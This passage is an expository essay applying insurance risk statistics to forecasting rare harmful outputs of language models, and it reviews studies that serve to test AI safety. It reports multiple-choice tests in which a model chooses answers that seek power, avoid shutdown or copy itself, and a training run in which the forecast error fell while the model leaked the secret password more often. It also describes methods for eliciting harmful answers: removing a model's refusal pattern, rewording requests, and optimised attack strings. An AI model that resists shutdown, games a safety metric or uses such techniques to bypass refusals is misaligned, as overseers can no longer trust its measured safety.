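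If evaluators know the share of each kind of query, they can correct for this by weighting the test results before calculating ES. If they don't, they can treat the test's ES as a cautious estimate of average harm in actual use. By the representation theorem, the 95% ES is the highest average harm that could result from any mix of the test prompts in which none is more than 20 times as common as it was in the test. With 901 equally weighted prompts, that covers any mix in which no single prompt makes up more than 2.2% of queries. The estimate doesn't account for kinds of prompt that the test left out, or for the possibility that the model will give a much worse answer to the same prompt on another day.

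### When harms compound

Subadditivity concerns the sum of two losses, but some harms are worse together than the sum of their separate losses. Suppose one company's agent leaks passwords and another's lets anyone with a password make payments. Each failure alone causes a loss of 100, as before, but both together cause a loss of 500 instead of 200. If they always fail together, the 95% ES of the total is 400. The two separate figures of 80 add up to only 160, so treating their sum as an upper limit would greatly understate the risk. Positive homogeneity can fail for a similar reason, since a hospital that can treat ten poisoned patients may not be able to treat twenty.

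An analyst can account for this by treating the extra 300 as a third loss with its own ES of 240, which gives the correct total of 80 + 80 + 240 = 400. But evaluators can find the extra loss only by studying the two systems together, and most evaluations test one model at a time. Until evaluators test systems together, the sum of separate ES figures is an upper limit only for harms that don't interact.

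### Checking the estimate afterwards

Banks and insurers backtest their models by comparing past estimates with what then happened. This is simple for VaR. Over 1,000 periods, losses should exceed the 95% VaR about 50 times, and a count of 90 would show that the estimate was too low. Testing ES also requires the sizes of those 50 or so losses, and a few very large ones can dominate their average.

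A deeper problem with ES is that it has no fair scoring rule on its own, as the statistician Tilmann Gneiting proved in 2011. A scoring rule is fair if, in the long run, whoever forecasts the true value gets the best score. Squared error is fair for forecasts of an average, and VaR has a fair rule too. The numbers used above illustrate why ES does not. A certain loss of 80 and a 4% chance of losing 100 both have an ES of 80. A fair rule would give a forecast of 80 the best score in both cases, and so would also give it the best score if a coin toss decided between them. But the true ES would then be 88, because the worst 5% of outcomes would consist of 2% with a loss of 100 and 3% with a loss of 80.

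Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that a fair scoring rule does exist for VaR and ES together. Developers who report ES should therefore publish the VaR as well, which requires no extra computation because the Rockafellar-Uryasev calculation produces both. The Basel rules also use both measures, setting a bank's capital from ES and checking its model by counting losses above the VaR.

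AI developers have an advantage over insurers because they can rerun a test the next day instead of waiting a year for more losses. A repeat run can show whether the expected shortfall (ES) of the test scores is stable. But checking an estimate of actual harm requires a record of how much harm the failures caused.

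## Can failures rarer than any test has shown be predicted?

A developer can rerun a test of 1,000 prompts every day for a month and still miss a failure that affects one query in a million. Over a billion real queries, that failure would happen about a thousand times. Reinsurers have the same difficulty with very large claims. McNeil (1997), in *Estimating the Tails of Loss Severity Distributions Using Extreme Value Theory*, studied 2,156 Danish fire losses of more than one million kroner from the 1980s. Only six fell between 50 and 200 million kroner, which is too few to set a price for covering that part of each loss. A curve fitted to all 2,156 losses mostly reflects the small ones.

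McNeil's solution was extreme value theory (EVT), the branch of statistics that describes maxima and values above high thresholds. EVT had long been used more to study floods and climate than in insurance.

### How the largest loss grows

Suppose n losses are independent and F(x) is the chance that any one of them is no larger than x. The largest is no larger than x only if all of them are, so

P(maximum ≤ x) = F(x)ⁿ

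This would be enough if anyone knew F precisely, but small errors in F become large ones. With 1,000 losses, an F(x) of 0.999 gives a 37% chance that the maximum stays below x, and an F(x) of 0.9999 gives 90%. EVT avoids the problem by working out which shapes the distribution of the maximum can take when n is large. Three simple examples lead to three different shapes, each time because (1 − c/n)ⁿ approaches e^(−c):

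- Exponential losses, with P(X > x) = e^(−x). The chance that the maximum is below log n + y approaches exp(−e^(−y)), called the Gumbel distribution.
- Power-law losses, with P(X > x) = x^(−1/ξ) for x above 1. The chance that the maximum is below n^ξ × y approaches exp(−y^(−1/ξ)), the Fréchet distribution.
- Losses spread evenly between 0 and 1. The chance that the maximum is below 1 − y/n approaches e^(−y), a case of the Weibull distribution.

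Increasing the number of losses from 100 to 10,000 adds about 4.6 times the average loss to the typical maximum in the exponential case. In the power-law case with ξ = 0.5, it multiplies the typical maximum by ten. In the last case, the maximum hardly changes because it is already close to the ceiling.

Ronald Fisher and Leonard Tippett showed in 1928 that there are no other possibilities, and Boris Gnedenko completed the theory in 1943. If the maximum, suitably shifted and rescaled, settles down to any distribution at all, it must be one of these three. A single formula covers them:

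H(y) = exp(−(1 + ξy)^(−1/ξ))

The tail index, ξ, determines the type of distribution. If ξ is above 0, the formula gives the Fréchet distribution, which has a heavy tail. If ξ is below 0, it gives the Weibull distribution, whose tail ends. As ξ approaches 0, the formula becomes the Gumbel distribution. Bell curves and lognormal curves belong to the Gumbel case. McNeil compares the theorem to the central limit theorem, which explains why averages of many different kinds of data follow a bell curve.

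### Losses above a threshold

Looking only at maxima wastes data, since a bad year may contain several huge losses. In 1974 and 1975 James Pickands, and separately Guus Balkema and Laurens de Haan, published a matching result for every loss above a high threshold u. Under the same condition as before, the excess over the threshold approximately follows the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ)

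Here ξ is the same tail index and β sets the scale. When ξ is 0, the right-hand side becomes e^(−y/β). The approximation improves as the threshold rises. An analyst can therefore pick a threshold, fit ξ and β to the losses above it, and calculate the probability of losses larger than any on record.

McNeil set the threshold at 10 million kroner, which left 109 losses, and estimated ξ at 0.50 and β at 6.98. The largest loss in the data was 263 million. For a loss above 500 million, the fitted curve gives

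(109/2,156) × (1 + 0.497 × 490/6.98)^(−1/0.497) ≈ 0.00004

or about one loss in 27,000.

The theorem doesn't specify where to put the threshold. The formula doesn't apply if the threshold is too low, and too few losses remain to fit it if the threshold is too high. Lowering the threshold from 10 million to 4 million kroner raised the estimate of ξ from 0.50 to 0.72. The expected payout on the layer from 50 to 200 million rose from 0.13 million to 0.24 million kroner per loss, which would nearly double the price. Removing the single largest loss instead lowered ξ to 0.39. McNeil suggests that an insurer might choose the lower threshold, even though the curve fits less well there, because charging too much is safer than charging too little.

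Some tails also have an upper limit. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025), in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*, analyse yearly flood losses in Germany from 1980 to 2013, measured as a share of the value of all buildings. The losses follow a power law at first, but the largest 15 or so fall increasingly short of it. A flood can't destroy more buildings than there are in its path, and the fitted curve ends at 0.28% of total building value. Extending the power law would give some probability to losses that can't happen.

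### From the tail index to expected shortfall

The tail index also determines how far expected shortfall (ES) exceeds value at risk (VaR). In a power-law tail, a share s of losses exceeds c × s^(−ξ), where c is a constant. VaR for the worst share p is therefore c × p^(−ξ), and averaging over that share gives ES:

ES = (1/p) × ∫ c s^(−ξ) ds, with s running from 0 to p

= c p^(−ξ) / (1 − ξ)

= VaR / (1 − ξ)

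For a generalized Pareto distribution with ξ between 0 and 1, expected shortfall (ES) is approximately 1/(1 − ξ) times value at risk (VaR) far out in the tail. ES is twice VaR at ξ = 0.5 and ten times VaR at 0.9, and it is infinite at 1. Embrechts, Frey and McNeil (2005), in *The Peaks–over–Thresholds (POT) Method*, put the 99% VaR of the Danish losses at 27.3 million kroner and the ES at 58.2 million, 2.1 times as much. The confidence interval for VaR runs from 23.3 to 33.1 million. The interval for ES is much wider, from 41.6 to 154.7 million, because a modest error in ξ has a large effect on 1/(1 − ξ).

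When losses have an infinite mean, their average never settles, because every so often a new record loss drags it upwards. Even a simple calculation can produce an infinite mean, such as dividing 1 by a number chosen at random between 0 and 1. No single loss is infinite, and Chen and Wang (2024) acknowledge in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* that there is only so much money in the world.

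Pooling stops working for such losses. For example, the Lévy distribution has a tail index of 2, and the average of 100 independent losses drawn from it has the same distribution as a single loss multiplied by 100. A hundred customers who shared such losses equally would each be far worse off than if each had borne their own.

Insurers can make the mean loss finite by capping what they pay, but the mean then depends on the cap. With ξ at about 1.4, raising a high cap tenfold roughly doubles the expected loss. This is workable for an insurer because the contract sets the cap, but an evaluator estimating harm to society would have to choose a cap and justify it.

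### How heavy is the tail of cyber losses?

Nobody has published enough AI losses to estimate their tail index. Cyber insurance is the closest line of business with published estimates, since its losses also come from software and one fault can affect many firms. Many studies report α, which is 1/ξ, so the table converts their figures to ξ.

| Kind of loss | Tail index ξ | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
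| Danish fires | 0.5 | McNeil |
| Marine liability | 0.8–1.1 | Albrecher and Beirlant |
| Banks' operational losses | 0.8–1.4 | Chen and Wang |
| Cyber incidents | 1.4–1.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Nuclear accidents | 1.4–1.7 | Chen and Wang |

On these figures, the mean cyber loss is infinite. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) reached the same conclusion for nearly every industry and type of incident, using 3,792 losses between 2008 and 2020. Their typical estimates of ξ were above 2. But they could use only about 3% of the more than 132,000 incidents they started with, mainly because the rest had no published cost. If large losses are more likely to become public, the sample would overstate how common they are.

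Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, found a finite mean for cyber losses. They used complaints to the French Gendarmerie, which polices mostly rural and suburban areas, so the victims were largely individuals and small businesses. Such victims have less to lose than a multinational, which may explain much of the disagreement. If so, the tail index of cyber risk depends on who the victims are, and the same would presumably be true of AI.

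The newest estimate concerns events that hit several organisations at once. In *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 and found more than 150 such events, including four known catastrophes. They measured size by the number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. An event ten times as large was five to seven times as rare, which implies a ξ of about 1.2 to 1.4. Extrapolating this trend, they expect an event 100 times as large as the biggest in their data about once in 206 years, with losses of $100 billion to $250 billion.

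That estimate uses the number of victims as a substitute for dollar losses. The four catastrophes are all among the ten events with the most victims, but one ranks only seventh, so the substitute is rough. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) also acknowledges that no real dataset can prove that a mean is infinite, even if an infinite-mean model fits the data best. For pricing, a ξ of 0.95 would be nearly as troublesome as an infinite mean, since ES would be 20 times VaR.

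### Measuring how close each query comes to failing

AI evaluators rarely have losses to work with, but they can measure probabilities, which can't exceed 1. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a study led by Anthropic researchers, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied extreme value theory (EVT) to probabilities instead of losses.

Testers usually take one answer per query and record whether it was harmful. If 1,000 answers are all harmless, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, by the rule of three. Jones and colleagues got more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour being tested for. One query might draw out dangerous instructions once in 1,000 attempts, and another once in a million. A single answer to each would probably make both look safe, although the first is a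 thousand times as likely to cause a failure.

With more queries, the highest p among them tends to rise. The aim is to predict, from perhaps 1,000 test queries, the p that one query in 100,000 will reach. Jones and colleagues convert each probability to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score runs from minus infinity at p = 0 to plus infinity at p = 1, so no forecast of the score can turn into a probability above 1. They then assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail, in which the chance of exceeding a score falls exponentially. Its logarithm is then a straight line:

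log P(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a below 0

They fit a and b by ordinary least squares to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that one query in n exceeds, they set the probability to 1/n and solve for ψ:

−log n = aψ + b

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

(The published formula has a minus sign in front of b, which is a slip.) Converting back with p = exp(−e^(−ψ)) gives

−log p = e^(b/a) × n^(1/a)

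Since a is negative, every tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same fraction.

Suppose that in a test the 1-in-100 query has a p of 0.001 and the 1-in-1,000 query has a p of 0.01. Then −log p falls from 6.91 to 4.61, which is two-thirds as much, and the forecast continues at that rate:

| Queries | −log p | p | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.001 | measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 0.01 | measured |
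| 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 0.046 | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 0.13 | forecast |

Among 100,000 queries, then, the developer should expect one that produces the behaviour about 13% of the time. Simply continuing the tenfold rise in p would have given 100%. (So would the misprinted formula, near enough: it gives 99%.)

The choice of the Gumbel has weaker support than the theorems behind it. Fisher and Tippett's result allows three kinds of tail, and Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with training, where a model's error falls predictably as computing power increases. They reason that searching more queries for the worst one is also a kind of optimisation. If the scores had a ceiling, as German flood losses seem to, the straight line would eventually overestimate the risk.

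### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiments covered ten chemical and nine biological substances that someone could use to cause harm. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries meant to draw out a key fact about making or handling it. Jones and colleagues put these queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the two corresponding base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants. To reduce computation, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which they could calculate directly from the model's probabilities for each word.

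They based their forecasts on 100 to 1,000 queries and checked them against sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Their baseline, which they call the log-normal method, fits a bell curve to all the scores, so ordinary queries count as much as extreme ones. The table gives average errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means a forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | EVT method | Log-normal baseline |
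|---|---|---|
| Highest p among the deployment queries | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries with p above a set level | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 1.3 | 2.5 |

EVT did better on all three. For the highest p, 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. But its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, so the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method is usually roughly right but occasionally very wrong, and a developer can't tell from a single forecast whether it is one of the bad ones.

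Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error for the highest p by 0.68, compared with 0.08 for the baseline. With 1,000 queries, the ten highest scores come from the top 1% rather than the top 10%, so they are more likely to belong to the tail that the theory describes.

Forecasts that are too low worry developers most, since they make a model look safer than it is. The EVT method underestimated the highest p 34% of the time, and the baseline 72%. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the EVT method leans towards caution, much as McNeil's insurer does with a low threshold. Forecasts that are too high can also cause harm, by leading a developer to delay a model or restrict harmless requests.

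The bottom row of the table matters because a harmful answer can be likely across a deployment even when it is unlikely for every single query. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%. For these forecasts, Jones and colleagues used 1,000 test queries and simulated deployments of up to 500,000 queries, reusing queries to reach the largest sizes.

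A model can give the same information in many different words, so a fixed sentence is a narrow target. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or more full answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key term. The method's forecasts of the highest p had an average error of 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, over deployments of up to 10,000 queries. Using the highest p from the test as the forecast, with no extrapolation, gave an error of 0.47. When no test query had a p above 0.5 but some deployment query did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

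This result is more encouraging because it is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it takes more computation. Sampling 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries means generating a million answers, and it still can't measure a p of one in a billion. Calculating p directly can measure values that small, but it requires the model's word probabilities, which an insurer or outside tester may not have.

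### Misaligned choices

Jones and colleagues also tried the method on behaviour no user had asked for. They wrote 107 multiple-choice questions in which one answer had the model seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. They then used about 100,000 versions of the system prompt (the standing instructions a business gives a model), written for different fields and personalities. The elicitation probability was the chance that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose the misaligned answer under a given system prompt.

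For the highest such probability, the EVT method was off by 0.05 on average and the baseline by 0.12, measured as differences in probability rather than powers of ten. But in many cases, a system prompt in the test had already made the model favour the misaligned answer, so a developer would hardly need a forecast. In the remaining cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18, a much smaller advantage for the EVT method. When the researchers combined answers to ten questions at a time, the two methods did about equally well.

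EVT beat the baseline more clearly when predicting how many system prompts would tip the model towards the misaligned answer, with an average error of 1.05 powers of ten compared with 4.10. Such predictions could help a developer whose customers write thousands of system prompts that it never sees. However, choosing option A in an invented scenario is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools, and Jones and colleagues say that answers to such questions may not match the model's behaviour elsewhere.

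### From test queries to real damage

All of these forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. That held in the experiments because both sets came from the same collection. A developer can approximate this by testing on past usage, but later queries may differ because people find new uses for a model and some try to make it fail.

Real use also requires extrapolating further than these experiments did. Their largest sets were at most about a thousand times the size of the test, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones means extending the line by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues argue that this "only requires slightly more extrapolation on the log-log plot". That is true of the distance on the plot, but the line may not stay straight that far, just as the German flood losses followed a straight line only until they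 reached the largest values.

Even an accurate forecast of harmful outputs would not measure the damage they cause. Insurers apply EVT to the size of losses, while Jones and colleagues apply it to how often a model produces a given output. Someone who obtains a harmful answer may already know what it contains, or may lack the skill or the wish to use it. If the damage per harmful answer had a tail as heavy as the heavier estimates for cyber losses, its average would be infinite, and even a perfect forecast of the number of answers would not give a finite expected loss.

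## How far can a tail with few observed failures be trusted?

Jones and colleagues forecast the riskiest query in a deployment by extending a straight line through the ten highest scores in a test. A computer will fit a line to any ten points, whether or not the rest of the tail lies on it. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, worked out where the error in such a forecast comes from. For the highest score in a deployment,

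forecast − actual score ≈ ranking noise + curvature − missing kinds of input

A positive total means that the forecast was too high.

### Noise, curvature and missing kinds

Ranking noise arises because nobody knows how rare a test score really is. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as one that about 1 query in 1,000 reaches. But in about one test in ten, at most 1 query in 10,000 reaches the highest score, and the line tends to be too high. In one test in twenty, at least 3 queries in 1,000 reach it, and the line tends to be too low.

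When the line is fitted to ten scores, the noise makes forecasts too high on average, which may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low only 34% of the time. With 44 test queries, a deployment of 891 queries and a perfectly straight tail, the average forecast equals the highest score expected in a deployment 2.7 times as large. Schwarzer and Niekum derive corrections that remove this bias exactly, but individual forecasts still vary widely.

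Curvature is the error from a tail that isn't straight. The forecast is too low if scores climb faster than the line as queries get rarer, and too high if they level off towards a ceiling.

A larger test doesn't always make the forecast more accurate. Schwarzer and Niekum took chatbot queries from WildChat that moderation tools had flagged, and measured how likely Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model from Alibaba, was to begin its reply with an offensive word. They then forecast the highest probability among ten times as many queries as in the test. The average forecast was too low with 1,000 test queries, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000.

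The remaining error comes from rare, risky kinds of query that the test happens to miss. If such a kind makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that a test of M queries misses it and a deployment of N queries contains it is

(1 − ε)^M × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose 1 query in 10,000 disguises a harmful request in some unusual way. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of a million will contain about 100. If the test contains none, the line fitted to its results describes only the ordinary queries, and the forecast will be too low if the disguised ones are riskier.

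By the rule of three, a test needs 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of including at least one disguised request. With only one, the other nine points on the line would still come from ordinary queries. For the line to describe disguised requests, the test must include many more than ten of them, which would take several hundred thousand queries.

Forecasts on natural prompts can be far too low. Schwarzer and Niekum tested eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, on WildChat prompts marked as toxic. For every model, the typical forecast was too low for at least some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no clear trend by model size. Since ranking noise pushes these forecasts up on average, some other effect must have pushed them down by more.

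Those factors somewhat exaggerate the problem, because they come from the worst size for each model and each forecast used only 44 test prompts, while Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000. An offensive first word is also a crude measure of harm.

### How much data the shape of a tail takes

A curve with an adjustable tail index ξ could follow a bend that a straight line misses, but estimating ξ takes far more than ten scores. With n results above the threshold, the standard error of the usual estimate is about

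(1 + ξ)/√n

For McNeil's 109 large fires, with ξ near 0.5, the standard error of ξ is 0.14. The 95% confidence interval for ξ runs from about 0.22 to 0.78, so expected shortfall (ES) could be from 1.3 to 4.5 times value at risk. With only the ten scores in an AI forecast, the standard error is about 0.3 even for a light tail. That is too large to show whether the tail is straight, so the method relies on the assumption that it is.

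Zhou used the same formula to work out how much data it takes to tell two models' tails apart. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each model needs

n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / difference²

| Difference in ξ | Results needed above the threshold, per model | Prompts needed if the threshold is the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
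| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

These figures are for a ξ near 0, and heavier tails require more losses. At a ξ of 1.4, the low end of one set of estimates for cyber losses, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ takes about 9,000 losses above the threshold in each group. Malavasi and colleagues had 3,792 cyber losses altogether.

Zhou's pilot study shows how a small sample can mislead. It compared Qwen2.5-3B with the same model with random noise added to its inputs. An automatic classifier rated the toxicity of 2,000 replies from each, so the top 5% contained 100 from each model. The estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28, and a standard test detected no problem with the fitted curves. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009. Applying the formula to the pilot would have revealed the problem. With 100 results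 and a ξ of about 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 0.25, so chance alone could easily produce 0.28.

Zhou proposes five checks for anyone who claims that two models differ in the shape of their tails, and fixed them before the main experiment:

- The models have nearly the same average score.
- They have nearly the same 90% expected shortfall (ES).
- Each has at least 500 results above the threshold.
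- A statistical test doesn't reject the fitted curve.
- The estimate of ξ moves by less than 0.05 when the threshold moves two percentage points either way.

The first two are included because the tail index is worth reporting only if it adds information beyond the average and ES. A pair of models that passes all five must also have confidence intervals that don't overlap and a difference above 0.10.

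In the main experiment, with four open models and 30,000 prompts each, ξ was between 0.9 and 1.2. For financial losses, values in that range would imply an infinite or nearly infinite mean, but toxicity scores cannot exceed 1. The curve failed the statistical test for three of the four models. For one of them, Mistral-Nemo, moving the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% changed ξ from 1.21 to −1.01, because many of its worst replies scored just below 1.

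Zhou then converted the scores to log-odds, which have no cap. At the top 1%, the curves now fitted all four models, and ξ was between −0.18 and 0. With the threshold at the top 3%, one pair still seemed to differ, by 0.139, but the result failed the stability check. None of the six pairs passed every check. The pilot had also used the capped scores, so both of its estimates were misleading and the difference of 0.28 between them was noise.

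Zhou has shown that these sensible precautions reject false claims, but not that they accept a true one on real data. Only one pair of models was similar enough in average and ES to test the main question, and its difference of 0.095 fell just short of the required 0.10. Zhou also acknowledges changing the scale and the threshold after seeing the data. In simulations with about 1,500 results per model, a true difference of 0.10 met the final criteria less than half the time. The 1,570 in the table is therefore a minimum, and Zhou suggests planning for a difference about 1.5 times the smallest one of interest.

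### Making failures common and correcting for it

Testers can also collect more information about each query by sampling many answers to it, because a model that refuses a request once may not refuse it every time. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests that weren't written to trick the model. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when only its most likely answer was counted. When 10,000 answers were sampled for each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

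The 74% is the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. It therefore depends heavily on the judge, the separate model that labels answers as harmful. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a completely safe model would appear to fail on 63% of requests. The result for Olmo suggests that the judge does better than that. If its false alarm rate were the same on every model, false alarms could explain at most 17.9 of the 74 percentage points. But anyone measuring a failure rate of one in a million needs a judge that raises false alarms even less often.

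Sampling 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from an altered model that fails often, then give each failure a weight to correct for the alteration. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. With k answers from the altered model, the estimate is

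P(harmful answer) ≈ (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer 1 time in 10,000, and the altered model gives it half the time. Each time the altered model gives that answer, it counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 answers from the altered model, it will appear about 250 times, so the estimated probability is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, which is correct. The same number of answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no failures.

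The weights, p(x)/q(x), distinguish this method from red teaming. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is not the same as estimating its probability. A red team's list of successful attacks doesn't include these weights, so nobody can turn it into a failure rate.

Angell and colleagues built the altered model by partly removing a pattern in the original model's internal activity that is associated with refusing requests. Removing more of it makes harmful answers more common, but also makes them less like the answers the original would give, so the weights vary more and the estimate gets noisier. They therefore mixed the altered model's word probabilities with the original's, or switched to the original after the first few words. They chose the settings with an automatic search on a tenth of the requests.

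The altered model must be able to produce every harmful answer that the original can. Mixing in the original guarantees this in principle, but an estimate from a small sample can still be too low. Suppose half of the original's harmful answers are of a type that the altered model gives only once in 100,000 tries. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss that type, and the estimate will be about half the true value. Over endless repetitions, the average estimate would be correct because a few estimates would be far too high, but a tester normally runs the method once.

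In the experiments, 500 to 1,000 answers from the altered model gave about the same estimates as 10,000 from the original. The method was also at least as accurate as ordinary sampling for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was greater for flattery, which was rarer.

The accuracy of the smallest estimates is unknown. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the reference sample of 10,000 answers contains about ten failures, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. At 1 in 100,000, the sample will usually contain none, and the researchers excluded queries with no failures from the comparison. They report a probability of 5 in a trillion for one request, but confirming it by ordinary sampling would be too expensive.

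Testers also need the model's weights to alter it this way, which rules out most outside evaluators of commercial models. Other methods may relax that requirement. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards partly written answers that seem to be heading for a failure. Schwarzer and Niekum warn, however, that deliberately causing many severe failures could itself be dangerous. Harmful text produced in a laboratory may do little damage, but an AI agent with access to real systems could do a great deal.

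### The same question in other words

A precise estimate for one query may be a poor guide to a slightly different one. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests, without trying to make them more effective. Rewording often changed the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase.

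That example takes the worst of 25, so it shows what a persistent user could find, not what usually happens. But in a test of 100 requests with 100 answers each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original wordings and 61% of the worst paraphrases. A benchmark that uses one wording per request could therefore rate a model as safe on a topic where another ordinary wording would often get a harmful answer.

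Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to predict the risk from new queries. They applied F(x)ⁿ, the formula for the largest of n losses, to elicitation probabilities, and estimated F(x) as the share of evaluation queries at or below x. If the riskiest query in the evaluation set has an elicitation probability of 0.5, the formula gives a probability of zero that any new query will exceed 0.5, even among a billion. The paper discusses extreme value theory but does not use its limiting curves, so the method can't predict risks above the highest one in the evaluation set.

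The new queries were also similar to those in the evaluation set. The researchers randomly put 30% of the 7,725 paraphrases in the evaluation set and the other 70% in a simulated deployment, so nearly every one of the 309 requests would have had some wording in both. The accurate predictions therefore show that the method can handle new wordings of familiar requests, but the experiment didn't test it on new topics.

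Combining the two approaches looks more promising. Importance sampling could replace the fixed-sentence probabilities that Jones and colleagues mostly relied on, and extreme value theory could then extend the better estimates to rarer queries, as Angell and colleagues suggest. But better estimates would not make the tail follow the straight line that the extrapolation assumes, and developers would still need test queries that resemble real ones. OpenAI has simulated deployment with realistic prompts, but according to *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), that method loses resolution when failures become rare enough.

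### Training a model to be predictable

Schwarzer and Niekum address this problem by changing the model so that the forecast fits it. They randomly split a large set of prompts into a small test set and a large simulated deployment, then use the test set to forecast the highest deployment scores. They adjust the model to reduce the forecast's squared error and repeat with a new split.

The researchers first tried this in a password game, where the model is told to keep a password secret and each prompt tries to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts contained strings of text that a computer had optimised to break the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. On passwords held out of training, the method cut the forecasts' squared error about 60-fold. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of more than 50 before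 training and about 2 afterwards. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error less than 6-fold.

In the other setting, an agent crosses a small grid and must avoid traps, which are plentiful in about 0.15% of the layouts. The new training method reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training to do the task better reduced it 15-fold. The new method did better only after a simple statistical correction to the forecasts, when it reduced the error 52-fold and ordinary training reduced it 26-fold. The researchers designed both settings so that the test set would usually miss the risky kind of input, which is the problem their training is meant to fix.

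Training on a forecast can also make it a worse measure, because the error can shrink without the model becoming safer. In an early version of the password game, the model became easier to predict by becoming more dangerous. The squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Schwarzer and Niekum then blocked adjustments that would directly raise a risk score. In their first attempt on WildChat prompts, the forecasts improved greatly, but the models stopped giving usable replies and mostly produced asterisks.

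Even the successful runs need careful reading. In the password game, the main method lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude, and forecasting a risk that small has little practical value. Lower scores can also bunch together, which reduces forecast error without making the tail straighter. When the researchers adjusted for this in a harder version of the game, forecasts were worse for the model trained with the main method than for the untrained model.

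A gentler version of the training, which changed the model very little, gives a more believable estimate of the benefit. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold in the harder password game and 3.2-fold on WildChat, which roughly halves the typical error measured in orders of magnitude. Most of that gain remained after the same adjustment.

The researchers also checked their models in ways not used in training. Forecasts still improved when they used five other fitting methods. They looked for passwords later in the reply, since the training had measured only the first word. Among 8,064 replies from an untrained model with 4 billion parameters, 388 leaked the password, 170 of them only after the first word. The trained model leaked it in none. These checks make cheating on the forecast less likely in this game, but outside evaluators would need to run their own checks, with tests the developer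 has not trained on.

### Inputs that nobody has collected

This training works only on kinds of input that the developer already has. A small test set could safely omit the optimised attacks because the larger training collection contained them, and Schwarzer and Niekum did not test kinds of input absent from training. Their method compensates for having few test queries, and importance sampling for having few answers to each query. Zhou's formula shows when there is too little data to estimate a tail's shape. None of the three can measure the risk from a kind of query that nobody has thought to include.

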